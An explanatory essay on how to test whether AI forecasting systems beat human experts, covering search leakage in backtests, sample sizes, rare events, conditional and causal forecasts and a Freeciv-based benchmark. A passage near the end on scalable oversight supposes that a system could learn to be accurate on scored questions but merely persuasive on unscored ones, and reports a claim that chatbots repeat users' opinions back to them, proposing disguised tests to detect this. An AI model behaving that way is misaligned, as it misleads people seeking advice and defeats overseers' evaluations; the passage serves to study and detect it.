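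Commercial search services leak too, and *ForecastGym* found information from after the cutoff in the filtered results of all three it tested. One of them, Exa, removed every result that it dated after the cutoff, but it had no date for 61% of results and kept those. In a backtest with Exa's results, a Gemini model had a Brier score of 0.080. That is better than the market or any model scored when evidence was collected live, which is itself a reason to suspect leakage.

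Removing the leaky pages can also make a system look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a page that contained misleading information until someone updated it. A filter that discards the updated page keeps the system from seeing the earlier information, which could have misled a forecaster at the time.

Paleka and colleagues also checked how often backtest questions give away their own answers, as the one about Queen Elizabeth did. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for a similar reason.

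Scoring only the resolved questions also penalises good forecasts. Suppose 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and a forecaster gives each one 20%. After one year, about two have happened, and only those questions have resolved. The forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.64, while someone who called all 100 events certain scores a perfect 0.

Some researchers write their questions from news reports after the outcomes are known, which causes a related problem. One question in such a set asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have asked in advance. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set correctly.

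### Small leaks in close comparisons

Careful testers can remove most leaks, but the few that remain matter when two scores are close. On one set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a backtested Brier score of 0.1076 for its system and 0.1110 for superforecasters. The difference is about 3% of the superforecasters' score. Leakage that eliminated the error on three typical questions out of 100 could produce that difference.

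Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), researches a question in up to ten steps. At each step, a language model updates a probability, a summary of the evidence on both sides and a list of open questions. BLF then combines the forecasts from five separate runs. It has stronger protection against using later information. Its search filters results by date, a second model discards results that still contain later information, its data tools stop at the forecast date, and it can't open websites that might publish the answer.

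BLF scored 71.0 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, where higher is better, and the superforecasters had 70.9 on the ForecastBench leaderboard in April 2026. Murphy does not present this as a tie. The scores would be weak evidence for one because BLF answered questions from late 2025, the superforecasters answered questions from 2024, and BLF's 95% interval runs from 68 to 74. BLF did better on market questions (84.7 to 80.3), for which it had the crowd's estimate, and worse on dataset questions (62.0 to 63.9).

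Murphy had another model check the search results from the first half of the test to see what had got past the defences. It flagged 21 of the roughly 1,380 results that BLF had read, or 1.5%. The share of questions affected was higher, because BLF reads many results for each one. At least one flagged result turned up on 14 of the 76 questions that involved web searches, or 18%.

These 14 questions were 7% of the 200 in that half. If leaks had removed all of BLF's error on 7% of questions of average difficulty, its score without the leaks would be about 69.9 instead of 71.0. The real effect of the flagged results was probably smaller, because some were false alarms, but the checking model may have missed other leaks.

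*OracleProto* (2026) found a similar rate in a larger check that included human reviewers. A model flagged 137 of 10,000 filtered search results as leaks. The reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 of the remaining results. A sample of that size could still miss a leakage rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 30 more leaks among the 10,000 results.

### Saving the evidence in advance

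A safer method is to save the evidence before the outcome exists. ForecastGym collects search results while its questions are still open and can replay them later. Testers still have to wait for the outcomes, but they can then compare many versions of a system on the same evidence without waiting again. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting companies use snapshots of past data to rerun a bot on an old question after changing its instructions. This is impossible with a human forecaster who remembers what happened.

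Saved evidence is of little use for testing models trained after the outcome, because their training data may include it. Stated training cutoffs are too approximate to rule this out. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month past its official cutoff, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The answer may have been a guess, since earlier news reports had discussed a visit. Outcomes are safe to use only if they occur after the model's release and the developer doesn't later add news to the model's standing instructions. Each new generation of models therefore needs new questions, and researchers must wait again for the outcomes.

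A system is also limited to the pages that someone saved, which puts it at a disadvantage if it would have searched for something else. The order of the results can still leak information about later events. El Lahib and colleagues describe a collection that ranked its saved pages with the live version of Google, so later events could still affect which pages came first, as in the Wuhan search.

### Consistency checks

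Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's consistency checks can detect some errors without any outcome, by finding answers that contradict each other. A person can see that two answers can't both be correct even if they can't tell whether either one is.

Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that people will land on Mars by 2035 and, when asked separately, a 20% chance that they will by 2040. Any landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2040, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Replacing both forecasts with 30% removes the contradiction. The table shows the sum of the two Brier scores in each case (lower is better).

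| What happens | Forecasts of 40% and 20% | Forecasts of 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Landing by 2035 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| First landing between 2035 and 2040 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| No landing by 2040 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The consistent forecasts score better whatever happens, so anyone can show today that the original pair was flawed.

Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2035 and a 15% chance by 2040. An expert who forecasts 12% and 11% contradicts herself, because anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040. An AI system's forecasts of 90% and 95% are consistent, but their errors add 1.28 to its expected total Brier score, compared with 0.002 for the expert's.

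Consistency checks can therefore show that a system makes mistakes, but not whether it is more or less accurate than experts. They are most useful for finding faults in systems that still contradict themselves. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues described language models as "not very consistent", citing tests Paleka had run with other co-authors. As models improve, passing the checks will become less informative, because a developer can make a system's answers agree with each other without adding any knowledge of the world.

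### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and others proposed, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Testers split forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the other group is competent and has the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer is usually to work out the right answer. Testers can score everyone as soon as both groups have finished, even on a question about 2100.

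The method gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that would otherwise carry no reward, but it discourages them from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Suppose a forecaster discovers an overlooked fact that raises her estimate of some risk from 3% to 10%. If she expects the other group to miss it and answer 3%, she gets the best score by answering 3% too.

A test of whether AI exceeds expert judgment is seriously flawed if it scores one group's forecasts by their agreement with a second group's. A system more accurate than both groups would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them, just as it would if experts graded its answers. Using other AI systems as the second group would not solve this, because the score would then reward agreement with those systems, including on any mistakes they share.

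### Whether short-term accuracy carries over to the long term

Short-term scores would be a good substitute for long-term ones if the same forecasters did well at both. Forecasting skill seems to extend to events most of a year away. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

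There is much less evidence about longer periods. A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts about slow-moving features of world politics, some of them 25 years ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls the study "the lone bright spot" but points out that it concerns people, not AI. Slow-moving subjects may also be unusually easy to forecast far ahead, since assuming that nothing will change is often right. AI systems could build a similar record by 2050, but if developers release a new model every six months, those systems would by then be about fifty generations old.

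The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity over the coming century, along with nearer-term events. The institute can score the nearer-term forecasts within a few years, but those scores may not show who is right about the threats over the century.

Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 1%. If the risk is the same every year, these forecasts imply chances of about 1.2% and 0.05% over the next four years. Both groups would therefore expect four years without a catastrophe, so that outcome would be almost no evidence about which group is right.

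Other near-term questions can help only if the two groups answer them differently. Suppose the more worried group gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone within two years, and the less worried group gives 30%. If AI reaches it, the odds that the first group is right rise by a factor of 4/3. Starting from even odds, it would take 11 independent results like this in a row to reach 20 to 1. Even then, the evidence would mainly concern how fast AI is improving, and someone can be right about that but wrong about how dangerous AI is.

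Accuracy may not carry over between subjects either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. These misses could amount to one large mistake, since AI's abilities tend to improve together. But the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may also work badly when a field is changing this fast. If so, a good record on elections and share prices is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict AI progress.

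In principle, a backtest could cover decades. In Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment, testers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. Talkie, a language model trained only on data up to 1930, comes close to this, and testers could immediately score its forecasts for the following ninety years. But Murphy considers it too small and too weak at reasoning to forecast reliably. Even with a better model, the people choosing the questions would know what happened after 1930, and their choices could reveal some of the answers.

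## How many outcomes a claim of superiority needs

Even after the outcomes arrive, there may be too few of them to tell which of two forecasters is better. The number needed depends on the true average difference between their scores, d, and on how much that difference varies from question to question, which its standard deviation s measures. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck pushes the measured one down as often as up. To pass 80% of the time, it must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8s/√n gives

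n = (2.8 s / d)².

If the gap is half as large, the test needs four times as many questions.

### The spring 2026 result on Metaculus

The 95% interval for the Pros' lead of 1.25 points per question in spring 2026 extends 3.62 points either side. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the multiplier for 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82, and multiplying by √99 gives an s of about 18. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would therefore take

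(2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions.

This number is calculated from the interval Metaculus published and doesn't appear in its report. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many questions would take more than five years, and by then developers would have replaced the models many times. Detecting the summer gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions, even if the variation were as small as it was in spring.

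With spring's variation, 99 questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. A large gap can need fewer. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points, and the interval implies an s of about 42. By the formula, detecting that gap takes only 34 questions, and the tournament had 93.

The same arithmetic applies to Brier scores. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true chances with one who is always 10 percentage points off. For events with a 50% chance, the true gap in their Brier scores is 0.01 and s is 0.1, ten times as large. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of scoring better on 100 questions and a 2% chance on 400. By the formula above, a test with 80% power needs 784 questions.

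### Rare events

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% and another says 3%.

| | Score if it happens (1%) | Score if it does not (99%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Forecast of 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 0.0103 |

The expected difference d is 0.0004. The difference on a single question is either 0.0008 in favour of the first forecaster or 0.0392 in favour of the second, which makes s about 0.004. The formula gives 776 questions, of which about eight come true. With so few events the normal approximation is rough, but the number of questions needed is certainly in the hundreds. If the true chance is 3%, showing that the higher forecast is better takes about 2,300 questions.

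This rules out a direct test for catastrophic risks. A government might reasonably spend three times as much to prevent a disaster with a 3% chance as one with a 1% chance, but it can't wait for eight disasters to find out whose estimate was better. Until one happens, the forecaster who gave the lower probability always has the better score. If 50 independent disasters each have a 3% chance, there is a 22% chance that none of them happens. Testers could use smaller disasters instead, such as floods in 800 districts, but skill at forecasting floods may not carry over to pandemics or wars.

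The same problem arises with any unlikely event. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. If 1% is right, it would take roughly 2,150 questions of this kind to tell the two systems apart.

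Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. The logarithmic score penalises errors near 0% more heavily, but it also varies more, so telling the 1% and 3% forecasts apart would still take about 1,140 questions. MacKay describes an asymmetric rule suited to earthquakes, in which a forecaster loses a little pay for each false alarm and a lot for dismissing a quake that then occurs. This rule gives her a good reason to be honest, but it would still take about 1,150 questions.

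An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 even-chance questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special insight into the even-chance questions averages 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions. The second forecaster wins with a lower average of about 0.1, although the first might be far more useful to someone worried about disasters.

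### Outcomes that move together

The formula assumes that every question adds independent evidence, which is not true of questions that all depend on, say, the same election. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 99 questions are worth 50. With 0.05 they are worth 17, and 1,650 questions are worth only 20. Adding more questions of the same kind can never bring the total above 1/ρ.

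Metaculus's interval treats its 99 questions as independent, so it is probably somewhat too narrow. The questions cover subjects from spaceflight to elections, which should keep the correlation low. Correlation is a greater risk for ForecastBench. In a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of political violence, and one regional war could affect many of them. The venture study's comparisons were dependent in a different way, because the same 30 outcomes settled all of them.

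Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a system over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that a given election is still undecided in only one of them. Some shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, would affect nearly every question in a period. Economic data are especially scarce. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of language models that read central-bank statements, concludes that comparing forecast accuracy with and without a suspect model takes more data than a macroeconomic series provides. A quarterly series yields four outcomes a year, so the 784 outcomes in the example from MacKay would take 196 years to accumulate.

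### Reporting the best of many entrants

Suppose ten equally skilled forecasters enter a tournament and five of them are AI systems. Each has a one in ten chance of coming first, so an AI system wins half the time. When one does, a report that AI beat every human entrant would be accurate, even though no AI system was more skilled than any of the people.

About two weeks before the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup ended, de Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places. If those ten had been equally skilled and tied on points, the chance of an AI win would have been 50%. The first AI win in a Cup is therefore weak evidence of superiority, though it counts against the idea that AI systems are still far behind.

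Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually. If the 173 bots and ten Pros had all been equally skilled, a bot would have come first about 95% of the time. In spring the Pros took the first nine places, which luck can't plausibly explain, although many of the bots were weak. Metaculus still considers its team comparison more rigorous, because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when more individuals are ranked.

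The best forecasters can be unlikely to win a tournament with many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

The most accurate contestant can lose because the best contestants give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while less accurate contestants scatter around them and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. If every event has an even chance, a contestant who always says 50% scores exactly 25 in total over 100 questions (lower is better). One who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. Against ten such rivals, the contestant who always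 says 50% loses to at least one 80% of the time.

The effect is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also concedes that the simulated errors are independent, whereas real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. But when two forecasters with typical errors of 10 and 15 points competed directly, the better one won only 78% of the simulated tournaments.

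Entrants can exploit this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. An AI developer who submits several versions of a system gets a similar advantage, even without intending to. The remedy is to choose the entrant first and then score it on questions that were not used to choose it, as Metaculus does with its bot team.

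### Questions on which everyone scores alike

If two forecasters give identical answers to half the questions, the difference between their scores on those questions is zero. This halves the average difference d but reduces s only by a factor of √2, so n doubles. In general, if the forecasters differ on only a fraction f of the questions, a test needs 1/f times as many questions in total. ForecastBench's many market questions with prices near 0% or 100% probably add little for this reason.

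Metaculus says its benchmark won't saturate, because the questions can keep getting harder. This works if better analysis produces better forecasts on the harder questions. But if a question is hard because its answer depends on chance, like the toss of a fair coin, every sensible forecaster says 50% and they all get the same score, as they would on a saturated benchmark.

### Whether people are already near the limit

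Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They base this prediction on a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves.

An AI system can't reduce the part of the Brier score that comes from chance in the outcomes, so its greatest possible lead over people is the average squared distance between their forecasts and the true chances. This is 0.0225 if their forecasts are typically 15 percentage points off and 0.0025 if they are 5 points off. Nobody observes the true chances, so no one can tell from the scores alone how far off the forecasts are.

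The best evidence that forecasts have little room to improve may come from sport and film. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets had 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports results and 6% less on box-office revenue. If large crowds with money at stake improve so little on simple models, a smarter forecaster might not do much better.

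Astral Codex Ten replies that these percentages make the improvement look smaller than it was. In the sports data, switching from the statistical model to the market improved predictions half as much as learning the two teams' records did. Leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. The 2010 study had partly addressed this objection by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model, so its advantage remained small.

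World politics seems to be more predictable than sport. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04. But these margins measure only what people have already achieved. The professional forecasters still score about 0.12, and we can't tell from the margins how much of that remaining error is due to chance.

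Astral Codex Ten uses three analogies to estimate how much room for improvement is left: the gain from simple models to prediction markets, the elite team Samotsvety's lead over other professionals, and chess programs' lead over grandmasters. If a market puts an event at 50% and the event will happen, the best possible AI system would give it a probability of 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the analogy. These are rough guesses, as the post says, and the Samotsvety figure relies on the team's own account of its record. The team's success doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim is about teams in particular.

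These guesses can be used to estimate how many questions a test would need. Suppose the market says 50% on every question, while a calibrated system says 64% on half of them and 36% on the other half. The system would give an average probability of about 54% to the outcomes that occur, and showing that it beats the market would take about 370 questions. With the advantage suggested by the chess analogy, 100 would be enough. If there is as much room for improvement as Astral Codex Ten expects, and AI systems achieve it, tournaments of the present size could show it within a year or two.

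### What would decide the question

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, "already" is premature, because the near-tie between AI and people in 2026 could mean either that people are at the limit of forecasting accuracy or that AI is still improving and will surpass them. The table shows two hypothetical cases, assuming independent errors and events with a 50% chance of happening.

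| | Equal skill, with room above | AI perfect, people near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| People's typical error | 15 points | 5 points |
| AI system's typical error | 15 points | 0 |
| True gap in Brier scores | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Possible further gain for AI | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Typical disagreement between them | 21 points | 5 points |

In the second case the AI system is as good as any forecaster could be, but proving that it is better than the people would take over 3,000 questions. A tournament with 99 questions would probably show no significant difference in either case.

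The trend over the next few seasons should help settle the question, and Astral Codex Ten predicts a decisive answer by about mid-2028. A 5-point lead for a bot team would probably be detectable within one season like spring's, and a lead that kept growing would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A score that stayed near zero while the underlying models improved at other tasks would support them, though it could also stay there because the Pros had started to rely on AI forecasts. If the score averaged exactly zero, about 140 questions would be enough to bring the 95% interval within 3 points either side.

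Disagreement between the two sides offers a test that doesn't depend on the trend. For any two forecasts a and b and an outcome X,

((a + b)/2 − X)² = ½(a − X)² + ½(b − X)² − ¼(a − b)².

If bots and Pros have equal Brier scores but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging the forecasts gives a score 0.01 better than either group's, so neither group had reached the best achievable score. Two forecasters who are both close to the true chances must also be close to each other. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because bots and Pros who read the same news could be making the same mistakes.

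## Judgments that no outcome settles

Many of the judgments people want from experts never have an outcome that could fully test them, no matter how long testers wait or how many questions they ask.

| Judgment | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a single event | How likely is a Democrat to win the 2028 US presidential election? | Repeated runs of the same election |
| Conditional forecast whose condition fails | How would the US economy have done in 2025 under President Harris? | A Harris presidency |
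| Causal judgment | Would a pause in training advanced AI make a disaster less likely? | The same world with the opposite decision |
| Explanation or research strategy | Should a campaign against colds spend its money on vaccines or on clean air? | The results of spending the same money the other way |
| Judgment of value | How should I vote? | Any event that would make an answer correct |

The outcome of a single event is weak evidence about its probability. If one forecaster gives the Democrat a 60% chance of winning and another gives 40%, a Democratic win favours the first by odds of only 3 to 2. Forecasting tournaments average scores over many events, which tests the forecaster but can't verify any one of her probabilities.

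A conditional forecast can't be scored against an outcome if its condition is never met. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, a LessWrong post, the author had three language models simulate reports of 2025 statistics under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump. All three projected better results under Harris. Because she lost, testers can score only the Trump forecasts and can't test the predicted difference between the two presidencies.

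Explanations are hard to score because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* reports that human forecasters mostly faulted leading AI agents for misjudging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would carry out their plans. This diagnosis may be useful, but it relies on expert judgment instead of outcomes. Outcomes can test an explanation only through the further predictions it implies. For example, if an agent thinks a minister is bluffing about resigning, testers can ask the agent to predict what she will do next.

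### Conditional forecasts

Testers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so unlikely conditions yield few outcomes. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave an American law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems a 1.5% chance of passing by the end of 2026. It put the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion at 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. To score 100 forecasts with conditions this unlikely, testers would need about 6,700 questions.

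They don't have to wait to check whether the forecasts fit together, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes about consistency in general. If A is the law and B the disaster,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

With Opus 5's numbers this is 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, so its forecast for the overall chance of a disaster should be 8.8%. Replacing the 62% with 8% would lower the total only to 8.0%. When a condition is this unlikely, the forecast that depends on it can be badly wrong and barely affect the check.

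AI systems did poorly on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test around 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures. It reports that the systems seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. The experts it consulted expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a benchmark to measure that improvement.

Karger and colleagues published figures for a related task, using models from 2024. Their combination questions take two events, such as a record high in the stock market and a recession, and ask for the probability of each combination of the events happening or not. Dividing one of these probabilities by the probability of the condition gives a conditional probability. On ordinary questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model 0.122 (lower is better). With combination questions included, the scores were 0.076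 and 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled.

The superforecasters never saw the combination questions. Karger and colleagues estimated their answers by multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were independent. The same method gave the general public a score of 0.096, even though the public had done no better than the best model on ordinary questions. So a model that had multiplied its own answers would probably have beaten 0.130. This suggests that the models had trouble combining probabilities and did not just lack knowledge of the events.

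### Causal forecasts

In Opus 5's forecasts, a disaster is almost eight times more likely if Congress quickly passes a law requiring a pause. Its explanation was that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also cause the damage. A policymaker who read the forecasts as advice would instead conclude that the pause itself makes a disaster more likely.

A small model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock, and the law has no effect on the chance of a disaster. After a shock, the law passes half the time and the chance of a disaster is 90%. Without a shock, the law passes 0.5% of the time and the chance of a disaster is 7%. Overall, the law passes 1.5% of the time. A disaster happens in 63% of the cases where it passes and 8% of the cases where it doesn't, which is very close to Opus 5's forecast. Even if the law halved the danger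 in every case, the 63% would fall only to 31%, still four times the figure without the law.

The policymaker needs P(B | do(A)), the chance of B if someone brings about A in the world as it is. The ordinary conditional probability P(B | A) also reflects whatever caused A.

Randomised experiments can measure causal effects, because chance decides who gets the treatment. The survey experiments that GPT-4 predicted were randomised. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models forecast study results from registrations and protocols, without internet access, and concludes that such forecasts can already be useful. So some causal judgments can be scored against outcomes, but nobody can randomly assign a national law on AI training.

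Forecasting systems don't necessarily learn to separate cause from correlation. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested models built to forecast series of numbers. In its tests, a third variable affected both the input and the outcome, as the shock does above, so a forecaster who ignored that variable would misjudge the effect of changing the input. Giving the models the variable's past values did not reduce their error. Language models, which were not among those tested, might reason about a shock as Opus 5 did.

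FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by prompting its system to forecast the outcome of each option separately, as if advising the person who will decide. The company says this works when one person decides soon, supplies the background and can't easily reverse the decision, as with many grants. Its evidence is that the system's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's. The system's ordinary forecasts have also been scored, but a customer has to assume that skill at those carries over to causal ones. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not solved the AI law example.

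Astral Codex Ten describes another approach, which is to ask for conditional forecasts that hold many other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The approach corrects only for circumstances that someone thought to include, and no study has measured how well it works.

### Replaying a game with one thing changed

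The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure causal forecasting in a world that researchers can replay. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built on Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization in which computer-controlled nations found cities, discover technologies and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 (about 300 lines of text and six maps in the published example), then answers questions about later turns, such as how many cities the Komi nation will have at turn 240.

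For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on. The altered copy shows what would have happened with that change, which real history can't. Lee and colleagues also propose checking probability forecasts, which a single election can't confirm, by replaying the same position many times with different random events. If Komi had more than 25 cities in 70 of 100 replays, they would know that a forecast of about 70% was right.

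In the first trials, Lee and colleagues changed a nation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. When told about the change, all nine models forecast the altered game more accurately on average, improving by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is modest evidence of causal reasoning, since a model could improve its forecast of the treasury just by adding 500.

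Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models were reacting only to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with an empty condition and 0.360 with the change to a republic, so the content of the condition clearly mattered. But 0.360 is worse than always answering 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported gains unless this check scored the forecasts against the unaltered game.

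The benchmark can't yet compare AI systems with experts. The only human trial had ten participants from the general public and 24 numerical questions, none about an altered game. The participants' pooled forecasts scored 0.154 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

Freeciv is also simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules. Astral Codex Ten hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the real world, which is plausible but untested.

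### From scored to unscored questions

If an AI system has a good record on questions with outcomes, people may also want to trust it on questions without them. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The system beats experts on questions that have outcomes.
2. Questions without outcomes call on the same ability.
3. The system answers both kinds of question with the same care and honesty.
4. Its answers to questions without outcomes therefore deserve more trust than the experts' answers.

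AI systems beat experts at some narrow tasks, such as the protein structure prediction tested in CASP. In forecasting, the best systems are about level with the best people, so they don't yet have a clear advantage that could carry over to judgments no outcome settles.

Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of whether the same ability works across different subjects, because they can be scored against outcomes but differ from the elections and statistics on which most forecasters built their records. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues contrasted two predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. The bot victory in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup was also a surprise,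 since forecasters had given it a 15% chance.

Events with a 15% chance do happen, and people may remember such misses better than forecasts that overestimated AI progress. But Astral Codex Ten also reports that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. If so, knowledge of the field helped more there than general forecasting skill. Asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. According to people at the institute, the forecaster then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

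Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that better models can be worse forecasters of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course, as in finance and epidemics. In the Freeciv games, a nation's treasury should fall below a model's 10th-percentile forecast 10% of the time, but it did so about half the time when the forecast was made 180 to 210 turns ahead. The models were too optimistic about treasuries, whereas forecasters have been too cautious about AI, so no single correction would fix both.

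There is some evidence that models use a shared ability on different kinds of questions. Across 30 models, scores on the Freeciv questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a range of 0.17 to 0.63 at single horizons. But this compares models only with one another, and the argument requires their advantage over experts to carry over from one kind of question to another. If that advantage comes from reading more sources, it should shrink on questions with little relevant material to read.

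*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts, estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction do not come from a validated method, and that governments owe the public reasons as well as numbers. A good record of forecasting elections would neither validate estimates of extinction risk nor supply those reasons. The same objection applies to experts' estimates, so it is not a reason to prefer them to an AI's.

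Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they can't fully check. One problem it faces is whether a system takes equal care over questions with outcomes and questions without them. Developers can reward accuracy when an outcome exists, but otherwise they often have to rely on human approval, which a persuasive but wrong answer can win. A system trained in both ways could learn to be accurate on questions with outcomes and persuasive on the rest, without any intention to deceive. It could easily tell the two apart, since a tournament question comes with a deadline and resolution rules and a request for advice usually doesn't.

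Astral Codex Ten claims that current chatbots, when asked for an opinion, at best decline and at worst work out the user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it. This is one writer's impression and not a measurement, but it concerns questions on which no outcome could expose a bad answer.

Testers could look for such a difference with questions that seem to have no outcome but do. A laboratory with an unpublished trial could ask a system for informal advice on which of two treatments to use, and separately present the same choice as a tournament question. If the tournament answers were more accurate over many trials, the system's tournament record would overstate the quality of its advice. The method can't test judgments of value, and it fails if the system recognises the test.

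### When the outcome itself misleads

Even a recorded outcome may not settle what the questioner wanted to know. Astral Codex Ten's question about halving the rate of colds could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording is read. According to FutureSearch's system, the United States has no routine surveillance of colds across the population. Whoever settles the question in 2040 may therefore have to use a substitute such as doctor visits, which could halve because fewer people with colds see a doctor.

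An AI system could beat experts on such questions just by reading the rules more carefully. Suppose that on five questions out of 100, the intended event happens but the rules require the answer "no". An expert who thinks about the event gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and a system that follows the rules gives it 10%. The system scores better by 0.80 on each of the five, or 0.04 averaged over all 100. That is twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, even though the system would know no more about the world than the expert.

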